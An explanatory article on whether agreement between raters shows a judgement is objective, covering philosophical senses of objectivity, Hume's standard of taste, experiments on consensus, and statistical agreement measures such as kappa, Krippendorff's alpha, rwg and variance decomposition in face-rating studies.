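# Agreement between raters as a measure of objectivity

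## Why would agreement between people show that a judgement is objective?

Agreement between raters is the degree to which different people judging the same thing reach the same judgement. Psychologists calculate it when several observers score the same recordings, journal editors see it in reviewers' reports, and AI developers check it in the human labels they use to train and test models. People in all these fields tend to treat close agreement as a sign that a judgement is objective, and wide disagreement as a sign that it is a matter of taste.

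Suppose ten people smell the same liquid and rate its odour from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). Each person is a rater, the odour is the item, and the ten together are a panel. Their ratings average 5 and all lie between 4 and 6. A second panel's ratings have the same average but run from 1 to 9. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. A narrow spread can suggest that the raters are reporting something about the liquid, and a wide one that each is reporting something about himself or herself, but either inference can be wrong. Ten people with no opinion may settle near 5 because it is the middle of the scale, and ten people may give widely different answers to a question that has an exact answer, such as the number of beans in a jar.

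### Three senses of "objective"

In one sense, a judgement is objective if it is true whatever anyone thinks. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, give the example of a computer screen, which would still be rectangular even if everybody believed it was round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives an example closer to rating, in which one person finds a room hot and another finds it cold, but its temperature depends on neither of them.

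A judgement can also be objective in the sense that all observers make the same one. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of the word and calls this one "concordant" objectivity. One tests for it by polling competent observers and checking whether their individual judgements agree.

Another kind is procedural objectivity. A multiple-choice test has it once someone has fixed the answer key, because every marker will arrive at the same score. The marking then involves no personal judgement, but Douglas points out that rule-bound procedures in general still involve values, because whoever designs the rules decides which inputs count and where the thresholds lie.

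Agreement between raters directly measures concordance, at least within the panel, but it is only evidence of truth. Beebe's *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, which reports experiments on how people think about disagreement, used the statement that there is an even number of stars in the universe. That statement is true or false whatever anyone thinks, yet a panel would have no reason to agree on it. Raters can also agree and be wrong, because they share an illusion or have values that lead them all to overlook the same thing. In addition, strict rules produce agreement by themselves. Douglas therefore regards agreement without such rules as stronger, since the raters had more ways to differ and still did not.

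Douglas leaves truth independent of all human thought out of the eight senses of objectivity because nobody yet has a way to check for it. People can check whether a result holds up under separate methods, as when a birdwatcher identifies a species by both colour and song, and whether they can reliably use the result to do something else. One person can make both checks alone, so agreement between people is not the only way to show that a judgement is objective, or always the best one.

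### From agreement to a common cause

The case for treating agreement as evidence of truth is an argument about causes:

1. The ratings lie closer together than they would if each rater had answered at random.
2. No rater influenced another, so no rating caused another.
3. So close a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Probably something acted on all the raters. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this pattern of reasoning the principle of the common cause.
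4. All the raters had the same item in front of them, so a property of the item is one candidate.
5. If no other candidate explains the match as well, the ratings probably reflect that property.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of objective qualities, which also starts from the idea that things around us cause our perceptions by affecting our bodies. Nagel adds that the same qualities act on things other than perceivers, and can exist when nobody perceives them. For example, heat raises the mercury in a thermometer even when the room is empty. The argument from agreement doesn't include this second point, because a panel of raters, however large, consists only of perceivers.

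How strongly agreement supports a judgement depends largely on whether the raters are independent, meaning that for a given item, one rater's answer gives no further clue to another's. Independent raters' answers will still be related if the raters are any good, because they are responding to the same item. Suppose that a rater says "yes" with probability 0.8 when an item has a certain property and 0.3 when it does not. Ten independent raters will then all say "yes" with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.107, if the property is present, and 0.3¹⁰, about 0.000006, if it is absent. A unanimous "yes" is therefore about 18,000 times more likely if the property is present. If nine of the ten simply copied the tenth, it is only about 2.7 times more likely, the same as for a single rater's "yes".

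Even a small doubt about independence does similar damage. Let *c* be the chance that something unrelated to the property made everybody say "yes", and *n* the number of raters. The ratio for a unanimous panel is then

[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8ⁿ] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3ⁿ].

When *c* is 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio for ten raters falls from 18,000 to about 3. For thirty raters it is barely above 1, so unanimity is weaker evidence in the larger panel. Thirty independent raters who each miss the property a fifth of the time would almost never be unanimous, so if they do all agree, the most likely explanation is the unrelated cause.

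Copying on this scale does happen. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites a study of blogs that deny climate change, more than 80 per cent of which relied on the same primary source. Raters can also influence one another without copying, such as by talking or by seeing earlier scores. *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide* (Kimbrough and Thrasher, 2025) reports two studies, with 731 participants, that varied whether an action in a short story fitted or violated the local consensus. Participants' own moral judgements moved towards that consensus, and they found even harmful acts more acceptable when the consensus supported those acts.

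Raters who never meet still have much in common. Ten people may all recoil from ammonia because of how human noses work. Raters may have grown up in the same culture, eating the same food, or trained in the same profession under the same teachers. They usually work from the same instructions. If a marking guide requires a low score for any essay without a conclusion, markers will agree about such essays whether or not the essays are good. Raters may also all respond to the same surface cue, such as neat handwriting. In that case the item is the common cause of their agreement, but through a property they weren't asked to judge.

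Whether one of these shared causes undermines the inference depends on the question. The human nose is part of the answer when raters judge whether people find an odour pleasant, but it is a possible source of bias when they judge whether the liquid is poisonous. Their agreement cannot reveal this bias, because they all share it. Douglas sees the danger as greatest in a panel of like-minded people, and sees no fully satisfactory solution. Raters need some competence, but high and uniform standards of competence make a panel less diverse.

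### Hume's qualified judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued for relying on competent judges. In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), he looks for "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled". On the opposing view, a feeling about an object does not represent anything in the object, so a thousand people may have a thousand different feelings about it and all be right. Hume grants that this view sounds like common sense, but says that common sense also rejects it in clear cases. Anyone who ranked a minor poet level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as a mountain.

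A story from *Don Quixote* illustrates how a majority can agree and still be wrong. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other calls it good apart from a slight taste of iron. The rest of the company ridicules them both, but when the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Each kinsman had detected something real, even though their reports differed from each other as well as from the majority's view.

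Hume concludes from this that only agreement between good critics matters. These critics have strong sense and delicate perception, have practised and compared many works, and have cleared their minds of prejudice. He takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste. He still allows blameless differences, which come from temperament and from the customs of an age or country. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty.

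Critics have long charged the essay with circularity. If good judges are the people who admire good works, and good works are the ones that good judges admire, the standard explains nothing. The usual defence is that one can recognise practice, or freedom from prejudice, without first knowing which works are good. That seems right, but the story of the cask makes the problem look easier than it is, because the key at the bottom confirmed the tasters' verdict and nothing comparable can confirm a verdict on a poem. Readers of Hume still dispute whether the joint verdict of good critics is evidence of beauty or is what beauty consists in. If it is the latter, agreement between qualified judges needs no further fact behind it, and there is much less reason to look for a common cause in the object. Good critics also tend to share an education, so excluding incompetent judges brings back one of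 the rival explanations, that the judges may agree because of their shared training.

### Reliability and validity

The word "objective" covers two separate questions, reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the ratings would come out the same if somebody repeated them. Validity is how far they measure the property in question. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable. A man who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every time, and ten friends who read the dial for him will all agree on that wrong figure. Averaging many readings would not remove this constant error. If the scale instead varied at random between 68 and 72, he would quickly notice the fault, and the average would be close to 70.

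Validity also depends on what a measurement is used for. The faulty scale is no good for deciding whether the man is under a 71-kilo limit, but it can still measure exactly how much weight he has lost since last month, because the error is the same in both readings and cancels out. Similarly, a panel of harsh reviewers can rank ten papers correctly while scoring every one too low.

### Do people infer objectivity from consensus?

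Ordinary people do infer objectivity from high agreement, whatever its cause. Psychologists usually study this by asking people whether, if someone disagrees with them about a claim, both can be right or one must be mistaken. They count "one must be mistaken" as treating the claim as objective. Beebe put the question to 192 undergraduates at the University at Buffalo, using a set of 24 claims. On average, 64 per cent gave the objectivist answer about factual claims, 34 per cent about ethical claims and 10 per cent about claims of taste. The more disagreement in society the students perceived over a claim, the less often they treated it as objective. In a second experiment, 195 other students estimated that disagreement before answering the question instead of afterwards. The figure for ethical claims fell slightly, to 29 per cent, while those for fact and taste did not change significantly.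 When a third group answered about a named opponent, such as a senior biology major at their own university, the figure for ethical claims rose to 43 per cent.

In the first study of *Can only one person be right?* (Heiphetz and Young, 2016), 84 children aged four to six and 49 adults showed a similar pattern. Both groups more often said that only one person could be right when a moral belief was widely shared than when it was controversial. But the widely shared items set a kind act against an unkind one (sharing versus pulling hair), while the controversial items set two similar acts against each other (stamping on a foot versus hitting). The participants may therefore have responded to how close the choice was rather than to how many people would agree.

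Goodwin and Darley (2012), in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?*, isolated the effect of consensus by keeping an ethical statement the same and giving students different false percentages of fellow students who agreed with them about it. Students who heard that a majority agreed were more likely to think that the question had a correct answer than students who heard of much lower support. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, also found that people use consensus to infer whether a claim is true for everyone or only relative to some group, and they argue that this can be reasonable. Their participants were more likely to treat a moral claim as universally true when they heard that the vast majority agreed on it than when they heard that a bare majority did.

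Agreement might be evidence of objectivity because, if a question has a single answer and people are moderately good at finding it, their opinions should converge, whereas they should split if the answer depends on each person's situation. Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, give an example in which 49 per cent of people think it is summer, 49 per cent think it is winter and 2 per cent think it is autumn. The even split suggests that the season is relative to something, in this case the hemisphere, but the 2 per cent should still suspect that they are mistaken. How people interpret a split also depends on their prior expectations. If opinion divided 75 to 25 over a scientific claim, most people would suppose that the minority had made an error, but if it divided the same way over the beauty of a piece of music, they would suppose that the minority had a different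 sensibility. Sytsma and colleagues also distinguish "universal" from "objective". A claim could hold for everyone and still depend on human minds, if all human minds were alike in the relevant way.

Pölzler and Wright judge that studies like these replicate reasonably well, but that many may not measure beliefs about objectivity at all. In an earlier questionnaire, Goodwin and Darley (2008) counted the answer "It could be that you are mistaken, and the other person is correct" as a denial of objectivity. But someone who firmly believes there is a single right answer, and is modest about having found it, would choose the same response.

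People are much worse at asking whether a consensus is independent. Yousif and colleagues had 240 adults in the United States read invented news articles about the Japanese economy and rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same five articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A control group read one article on each side. The experimenters repeated the study with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, so that readers could not assume journalists had vetted the source. They then repeated it with the news articles, this time asking readers to identify the sources before giving a rating.

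| Experiment | Four sources, points above control | One repeated source, points above control |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, sources identified first | 14 | 11 |

The difference between four sources and one was not statistically significant in any of the three. The difference may not be zero, but one source repeated four times clearly had most of the effect of four separate sources. Inattention does not explain this, because readers in every group identified the sources at well above chance. In a further experiment, people rated the two kinds of consensus alike even right after saying that independent sources are more believable. They did discount repetition when the claim was about something a person could see directly, such as an event with witnesses.

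## What do the average and the standard deviation of ratings tell us?

The average, or mean, of a set of ratings is their sum divided by the number of raters. The variance is the average squared difference between each rating and the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Several of the formulas below use the variance directly.

Suppose two groups of ten people rate how convincing an argument is on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first group, everyone answers 3, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0. In the second, five people answer 1 and five answer 5. The mean is still 3, but every rating is 2 points away from it, so the standard deviation is 2. Someone who saw only the means would think both groups found the argument moderately convincing, although nobody in the second group answered 3.

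The standard deviation also doesn't show how many raters gave the same rating. A panel that gives four 2s and four 4s has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and so does a panel that gives six 3s, one 1 and one 5. The first panel is evenly divided, while six of the eight raters in the second agree exactly. A list of how many raters chose each number would show the difference.

### The ceiling on the spread

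A rating scale has two ends, and they limit how far ratings can spread around a given mean. Let the scale run from *a* to *b*, and let *m* be the mean. For any rating *x*, neither *x* − *a* nor *b* − *x* can be negative, so

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *x*² ≤ (*a* + *b*)*x* − *ab*.

Averaging over all the raters, the mean of *x*² is at most (*a* + *b*)*m* − *ab*. The variance equals the mean of *x*² minus *m*², and therefore

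variance ≤ (*a* + *b*)*m* − *ab* − *m*² = (*m* − *a*)(*b* − *m*).

On a scale from *a* to *b*, the standard deviation of ratings with mean *m* can be no larger than √((*m* − *a*)(*b* − *m*)). It reaches this limit only when every rater chooses one end of the scale or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, the limit is 2 at a mean of 3, about 1.32 at a mean of 4.5, and 0.62 at a mean of 4.9. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on statistical power in studies with rating scales, compares the shape of the limit to an umbrella. The limit falls to zero at both ends because a mean of exactly 1 or 5 requires every rater to have chosen that number.

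Items near the ends of a scale tend to look more objective than items in the middle because their ratings have less room to spread. Imagine that ten people rate two photographs for beauty from 1 to 5. A harbour gets five 2s and five 4s, for a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A sunset gets seven 5s, two 4s and one 2, for a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The sunset has the smaller standard deviation, but its variance of 0.85 is 49 per cent of the largest possible at its mean, compared with 25 per cent for the harbour. The largest possible variance is (*m* − *a*)(*b* − *m*), where *m* is the mean and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest points on the scale. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* derives the ratio of the variance to this maximum as a measure of spread that does not depend on the mean.

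The ratio is a useful check, but it doesn't show which photograph people agree about more. Nine of the ten raters gave the sunset a 4 or a 5, which most people would call agreement, and the single 2 accounts for most of its variance. The ends of the scale may also hide differences that no later calculation can recover, because two people who both answer 5 may find the sunset beautiful to very different degrees but have no higher number to choose. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, suggests testing the scale before collecting the ratings and, if answers bunch at one end, widening it to nine points or rewording the labels.

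### Comparing the spread with random answers

A standard deviation of 1 means little without something to compare it with. Organisational psychologists, who often need to know whether they may average the answers of a work team, use an index called *r*wg that compares the observed variance with the variance of random answers. If raters pick each of *A* options with equal probability, the variance is (*A*² − 1) ÷ 12, which on five points is 2. The index is then

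*r*wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ 2).

A unanimous panel scores 1, and a panel answering at random scores about 0. The panel that split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4, so it scores −1. The inventors of the index attributed negative values to sampling error and advised researchers to reset them to 0. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, objects that this discards information, because a strongly negative value is a sign of two opposed groups. One alternative is to divide by the largest possible variance, 4, instead of 2. The split panel then scores 0, and random answering scores 0.5.

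The choice of baseline is the index's weakest point. People without an opinion usually choose 3 more readily than 1. If they choose equally among 2, 3 and 4, their variance is 0.67 and *r*wg is also 0.67, so a panel without an opinion appears to agree moderately well.

The index also inherits the effect of the ceiling. It comes to 0.50 for the harbour and 0.58 for the sunset. A rival index, *a*wg, divides by the ceiling at the observed mean:

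*a*wg = 1 − 2 × variance ÷ [(*m* − *a*)(*b* − *m*)].

This gives 0.50 for the harbour and 0.03 for the sunset, which reverses the order. O'Neill reports that the inventors of *a*wg found a correlation of 0.63 between mean ratings and the version of *r*wg for questionnaires with several questions. Another problem with that version is that it rises steeply with the number of questions. If the average variance is 1.5, three quarters of what random answering would produce, *r*wg is 0.25 for one question and 0.77 for ten.

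The score also depends on the number of raters. Researchers usually calculate a sample's variance by dividing by the number of raters minus one, but the baseline of 2 includes no such adjustment. If ratings are split evenly between 1 and 5, the variance is 5.3 with four raters and 4.04 with a hundred, so the larger panel gets a better score for the same pattern of answers.

### Mid-scale averages in word ratings

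Psychologists keep large collections of word ratings, from which they choose words for experiments. In one of the best known, about 25 people rated each of 40,000 English words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). A concrete word refers to something the senses can experience. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, plotted the means and standard deviations of the 14,592 nouns over all the combinations that 25 ratings could produce. Many combinations with a mean near 3 and a small standard deviation were possible, but only a handful of nouns had a mean near 3 and a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Raters agreed about words at the two ends of the scale, especially the concrete end, and mostly disagreed about words in the middle. Some of this disagreement may come from ambiguity. A "deed" can be a heroic act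 or a document that proves ownership, and a rater who sees the word alone has to pick one.

Raters also disagree about words whose means are well away from the exact middle of the scale. Pollock found many words with a mean of about 2, apparently on the abstract side, and a standard deviation above 1. If every rating of a word with a mean of exactly 2 were between 1 and 3, the standard deviation could be at most √((2 − 1)(3 − 2)) = 1. A larger standard deviation therefore shows that some raters put the word on the concrete side.

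This matters for the well-known finding that people remember concrete words better than abstract ones. Pollock tabulated twelve experiments on concreteness, in memory and other tasks. Ratings of the abstract words had an average standard deviation above 1 in all twelve, while ratings of the concrete words had one below 1 in eleven. Such experiments may have compared words that people agree are concrete with words that people disagree about. Pollock then ran three memory experiments using words on which raters did agree. The first two found no advantage for concrete words, but the third, which added a further control, found one. The effect therefore seems real, though many of the words used in earlier experiments were badly chosen.

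Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, dispute Pollock's view that the pattern shows people's judgements of concreteness to be largely either-or. They point out that the numbers on a rating scale are in order but need not be equal steps apart. Suppose that impressions of a word follow a single bell curve centred on the middle of a five-point scale, and that raters answer 2, 3 or 4 only when their impression lies within 0.3 standard deviations of that centre. About 38 per cent will then answer 1 and another 38 per cent will answer 5. The ratings will have a standard deviation of about 1.8 and appear to come from two opposed groups, although most of the underlying impressions are close together. Taylor and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates where raters place the boundaries between adjacent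 numbers. *CzeLex*, a recent collection of ratings for 9,601 Czech words, follows that advice.

In another reply, the psychologists Neath and Surprenant asked whether concreteness ratings predict memory less well for words whose ratings have a large spread. Both Taylor and colleagues and *Concreteness ratings for 36,000 Estonian words* report that they do not. This is good evidence that a mid-scale average is informative, but it is compatible with Pollock's main point. An average of 3 for "deed" may reflect quite accurately how raters divide between two meanings of the word, and so predict how well a group of people will remember it. It doesn't show that anyone finds deeds half concrete.

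An average near the middle of a scale can mean that raters agree a word is neutral or that they disagree about it. Taylor and colleagues describe a collection in which people rated how masculine or feminine words are, from 1 to 7. "Bridegroom" and "name" both average about 4, but the spread is large for "bridegroom" and small for "name", which raters agree is neutral. The spread distinguishes a neutral word from a contested one, but finding out how raters disagree requires their individual ratings. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) examined the 25 individual ratings of each mid-scale English word, grouped the words by pattern, and found several kinds of systematic disagreement. It advises researchers to filter such words out or treat them in finer detail before using them in computer models.

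### Agreeing on one item and telling items apart

A small spread on one item does not show that raters can tell one item from another. Raters who answer 4 to everything have a standard deviation of 0 on every item, and their ratings contain no information about any of them. For this reason many measures of reliability compare the differences between items with the differences between raters. In the simplest version,

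reliability = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + error variance).

The intraclass correlation is the best-known measure of this type.

Hallgren gives the example of trained observers who rate therapists' empathy from 1 to 5. At a community clinic, the therapists vary widely. At a university clinic, all the therapists have been thoroughly trained in empathy, and nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 at both clinics, while the variance between therapists is 1 at the community clinic and 0.1 at the university clinic. Reliability is then 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80 at the first and 0.1 ÷ 0.35 = 0.29 at the second. The observers' ratings of any one therapist lie equally close together at both clinics, but the therapists at the university clinic differ less from one another. So a low reliability may reflect the choice of items rather than imprecise raters.

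Raters can also agree on the order of items while disagreeing on every score. If one marker gives three essays 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between their marks is 1. The constant two-mark gap matters when essays are judged against a fixed limit, such as a pass mark, but not when they are ranked. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, distinguishes agreement on scores from agreement on order and warns that either can be high when the other is low.

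### Agreement on categories

When raters assign labels instead of numbers, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It can be high just by chance. Hallgren imagines two people who each label 10 per cent of patients "depressed" at random. They would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent of the patients.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

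κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In Hallgren's worked example, two raters judge 100 people for depression. They agree that 37 have it and 42 do not, so *p*ₒ is 0.79. One rater finds depression in 50 people and the other in 45, so *p*ₑ is 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.29 ÷ 0.50 = 0.58.

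Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For labels, it is usually 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings, it can be the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items, whereas Cohen's kappa works only for two raters who both labelled every item.

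### A rare category

Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had two trained annotators read 50 news articles and mark nine features that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. One of these, the "Bandwagon Effect", is an appeal to how many people already believe something. The annotators agreed on whether it was present in 45 of the 50 articles, or 90 per cent. But one marked it in only three articles and the other in four, so chance agreement was already very high:

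*p*ₑ = 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.87, and κ = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

The low kappa is informative here, although statisticians often call such a result a paradox and Hallgren describes kappas for rare categories as unrepresentatively low. If one annotator marked three articles, the other marked four, and they disagreed on five, then at least one of them saw a bandwagon appeal in six articles, but both saw it in only one of those. Nearly all of their 90 per cent agreement comes from articles in which neither found anything. The better objection to the 0.23 is that fifty articles contain too few bandwagon appeals to show how well people recognise them. If the annotators had made the same number of marks but had two marked articles in common, kappa would have been 0.54, and if they had none in common, it would have been −0.07.

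The annotators disagreed in a different way over "Negativity Bias", another of the nine features. One marked it in 24 articles and the other in 11, and kappa was 0.47. That is the highest kappa possible with those totals, so all 11 of the stricter annotator's articles must have been among the other's 24. This overlap supports Fettach and De Bie's explanation that the annotators applied different thresholds.

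We can also use their counts to calculate other coefficients for the same two features. The *S* coefficient assumes that each label would occur equally often by chance. Gwet's AC1, designed for cases where one label is much more common than the other, sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average rate at which the two raters use the label.

| Coefficient | Bandwagon Effect | Negativity Bias |
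|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| *S* | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The annotators agreed better about the Bandwagon Effect by the first three measures, and better about Negativity Bias by the last two. The last column shows that alpha and kappa can differ slightly, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for researchers who label text, treats them as equivalent when there are two raters and no gaps in the data. They differ because kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate, while alpha estimates it from the pooled labels and so counts a difference in threshold as disagreement.

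Researchers have not settled which correction for chance is right. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost all experts reject plain percent agreement but disagree about how to estimate chance. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about what raters do when they are unsure. Kappa's baseline is a rater who labels every article at random, which is not what a trained annotator does when she reads an article and finds no bandwagon appeal in it. But an annotator who never noticed such appeals would also leave nearly every article unmarked, and we could not detect this from a coefficient of 0.89.

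### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers often look up their coefficient in a table of verbal grades. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed the most popular one in 1977. They called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but offered no evidence for these boundaries. Krippendorff advised researchers to discount conclusions from variables with agreement below 0.67, draw only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, and save definite ones for values above 0.80. The kappa of 0.58 in Hallgren's example and the average of 0.53 across the nine features in the news articles are therefore moderate by Landis and Koch's grades but too low to use by Krippendorff's. Hallgren adds that Krippendorff based his limits on his own work in content analysis and accepted that other studies might need different ones.

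The customary minimum for *r*wg is 0.70, which O'Neill traces to a personal communication in 1987 that "amounted to no more than a phone call". Defenders of the figure borrow it from reliability, where 0.70 is also a common minimum, but reliability concerns the consistency of scores rather than their closeness, which is what *r*wg measures. Stemler's more general objection to grading kappas is that two of them are comparable only if the labels were equally common in both studies.

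Some minimum level of agreement is still necessary when a decision depends on the ratings, and it makes sense to set it according to how serious a mistake would be. O'Neill cites the advice to demand more agreement when ratings will affect someone's job than when they will be used in exploratory research. James describes a proposal to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and instead compare a panel's agreement with the level reached when the same labelling is repeated.

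To choose a coefficient, James advises starting with the type of data, the number of raters and whether any ratings are missing. Cohen's kappa suits two raters who have labelled every item, and Krippendorff's alpha suits larger or incomplete panels. On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa or an alpha with squared differences counts near misses as partial agreement. The measure also has to match how the labels will be used. Of the nine features in the news articles, "Hindsight Bias" had the highest kappa, 0.63, for whether an article contained it. But it had the lowest overlap of the nine, 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, when Fettach and De Bie compared the exact words that each annotator had marked. A researcher could use those labels with some confidence to sort articles, but not to highlight passages.

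James also recommends publishing a confidence interval, which would have shown how uncertain the 0.23 was, and stating how common each label was. O'Neill advises reporting several indices of different types, and Hallgren asks for the exact variant of each, since software packages offer many under similar names. It is most useful to publish the individual ratings, or at least a count of who gave which label to how many items. Readers can calculate any of these coefficients from such data, but they can rarely recover the ratings from a coefficient.

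## How much disagreement is error, and how much is a stable difference between people?

When one person rates a face 3 out of 7 for attractiveness and another rates it 5, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have answered carelessly and would give a different number tomorrow. A standard deviation or kappa from a single round of ratings can't separate these possibilities, so researchers use a retest design, in which every rater judges the same items twice. If the two people answer 3 and 5 again, they probably do see the face differently, but if they answer 5 and 3, the first gap was probably noise.

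Raters' consistency with themselves also limits how far they can agree with one another, since a second person can hardly predict someone's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. In *Once More*, a study of facial attractiveness, Hönekopp (2006) explains that the meaning of a correlation between two people therefore depends on how consistent each of them is. Two people's ratings of the same faces typically correlate at between 0.3 and 0.5. If each person's two rounds of ratings also correlated at only 0.40, a correlation of 0.40 between people would be the highest possible, and everything stable in their judgements would be shared. If each person's two rounds correlated at 0.80 instead, the same correlation between people would mean that half of what was stable was private.

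### Splitting the variance

To put numbers on this, researchers treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + residual.

In an example from Hönekopp, the average ratings of Peter, Paul and Mary are 3, 4 and 5. Those differences are item effects. Jessica rates the three 1, 2 and 3 every time, so she ranks them in the same order as the average but has a rater effect of −2. Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7 every time. Her unusually high rating of Mary is mostly a rater-by-item effect, also called private taste. The residual is whatever changes unpredictably from one round of ratings to the next.

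If Anne had rated Mary only once, we couldn't tell whether the 7 reflected her taste or a mistake. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes a simpler model for data in which each person rates an item once. The model accounts for people who find all jokes funnier than others do, but not for people who like particular jokes, so those preferences are counted in the residual along with error.

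In his first experiment, Hönekopp asked 31 people to rate 77 faces from 1 to 7, then rate them again a week later. The variance in their ratings divided as follows.

| Source of variance | Symbol | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item: some faces get higher ratings than others | *V*ᵢ | 34.0% |
| Rater: some people give higher ratings than others | *V*ᵣ | 12.6% |
| Rater-by-item: private taste | *V*ᵢᵣ | 32.7% |
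| Rater-by-session: people more generous on one day | – | 2.4% |
| Residual | *V*ₑ | 18.2% |

Several measures of agreement are ratios of these parts. The intraclass correlation for a single rater is the item variance divided by the total, here 0.34. If only the order of the faces matters, the rater variance drops out:

agreement with others = *V*ᵢ ÷ (*V*ᵢ + *V*ᵢᵣ + *V*ₑ) = 0.40

agreement with oneself = (*V*ᵢ + *V*ᵢᵣ) ÷ (*V*ᵢ + *V*ᵢᵣ + *V*ₑ) = 0.79

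Hönekopp observed correlations of about 0.40 between raters and 0.74 between a rater's two sessions, so the model fits fairly well. The formulas differ only in that private taste counts towards a rater's agreement with themselves but not with others.

Hönekopp's beholder index is the private share of the variance that is stable:

*bi*₁ = *V*ᵢᵣ ÷ (*V*ᵢᵣ + *V*ᵢ).

*bi*₁ came to 0.49 in this experiment, so private and shared taste were about equally strong. A second version, *bi*₂, adds *V*ᵣ to the private side and came to 0.57. Which version is right depends on why people like Jessica give low ratings. She may use low numbers for faces she likes as much as anyone does, or she may like them less. In a later experiment with 100 raters, Hönekopp found that people who gave lower average ratings also tended to look at the faces for less time. The correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.31,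 but they suggest that some of the difference is real and that *bi*₁ is somewhat too low.

### Ten raters, 200 photographs, two rounds

Attractiveness is an obvious place to look for private taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie compared judgements of attractiveness with judgements of five other traits. Sixty students at the University of York each rated 200 photographs on one trait from 1 to 7, with ten students per trait. Half the photographs were of international celebrities and half were of people famous only in their own countries, whom none of the students recognised. After a short break, and without warning, the students rated all the photographs again in a new order.

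For the unfamiliar faces, the students' ratings of how masculine or feminine someone looked correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with one another's. The students therefore agreed with one another almost as well as with themselves. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Some of the disagreement about dominance came from students rating inconsistently, but much of it came from stable differences in which faces they saw as dominant.

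Kramer and colleagues estimated the shared part of the judgements in two ways, by squaring the average correlation between raters and by subtracting *bi*₁ from 1.

| Trait | Unfamiliar faces, squared correlation | Unfamiliar faces, 1 − *bi*₁ | Familiar faces, squared correlation | Familiar faces, 1 − *bi*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| Age | 58% | 82% | 71% | 87% |
| Attractiveness | 37% | 69% | 26% | 58% |
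| Trustworthiness | 21% | 59% | 14% | 45% |
| Dominance | 14% | 45% | 23% | 56% |
| Resemblance to own parent | 1% | 18% | 1% | 20% |

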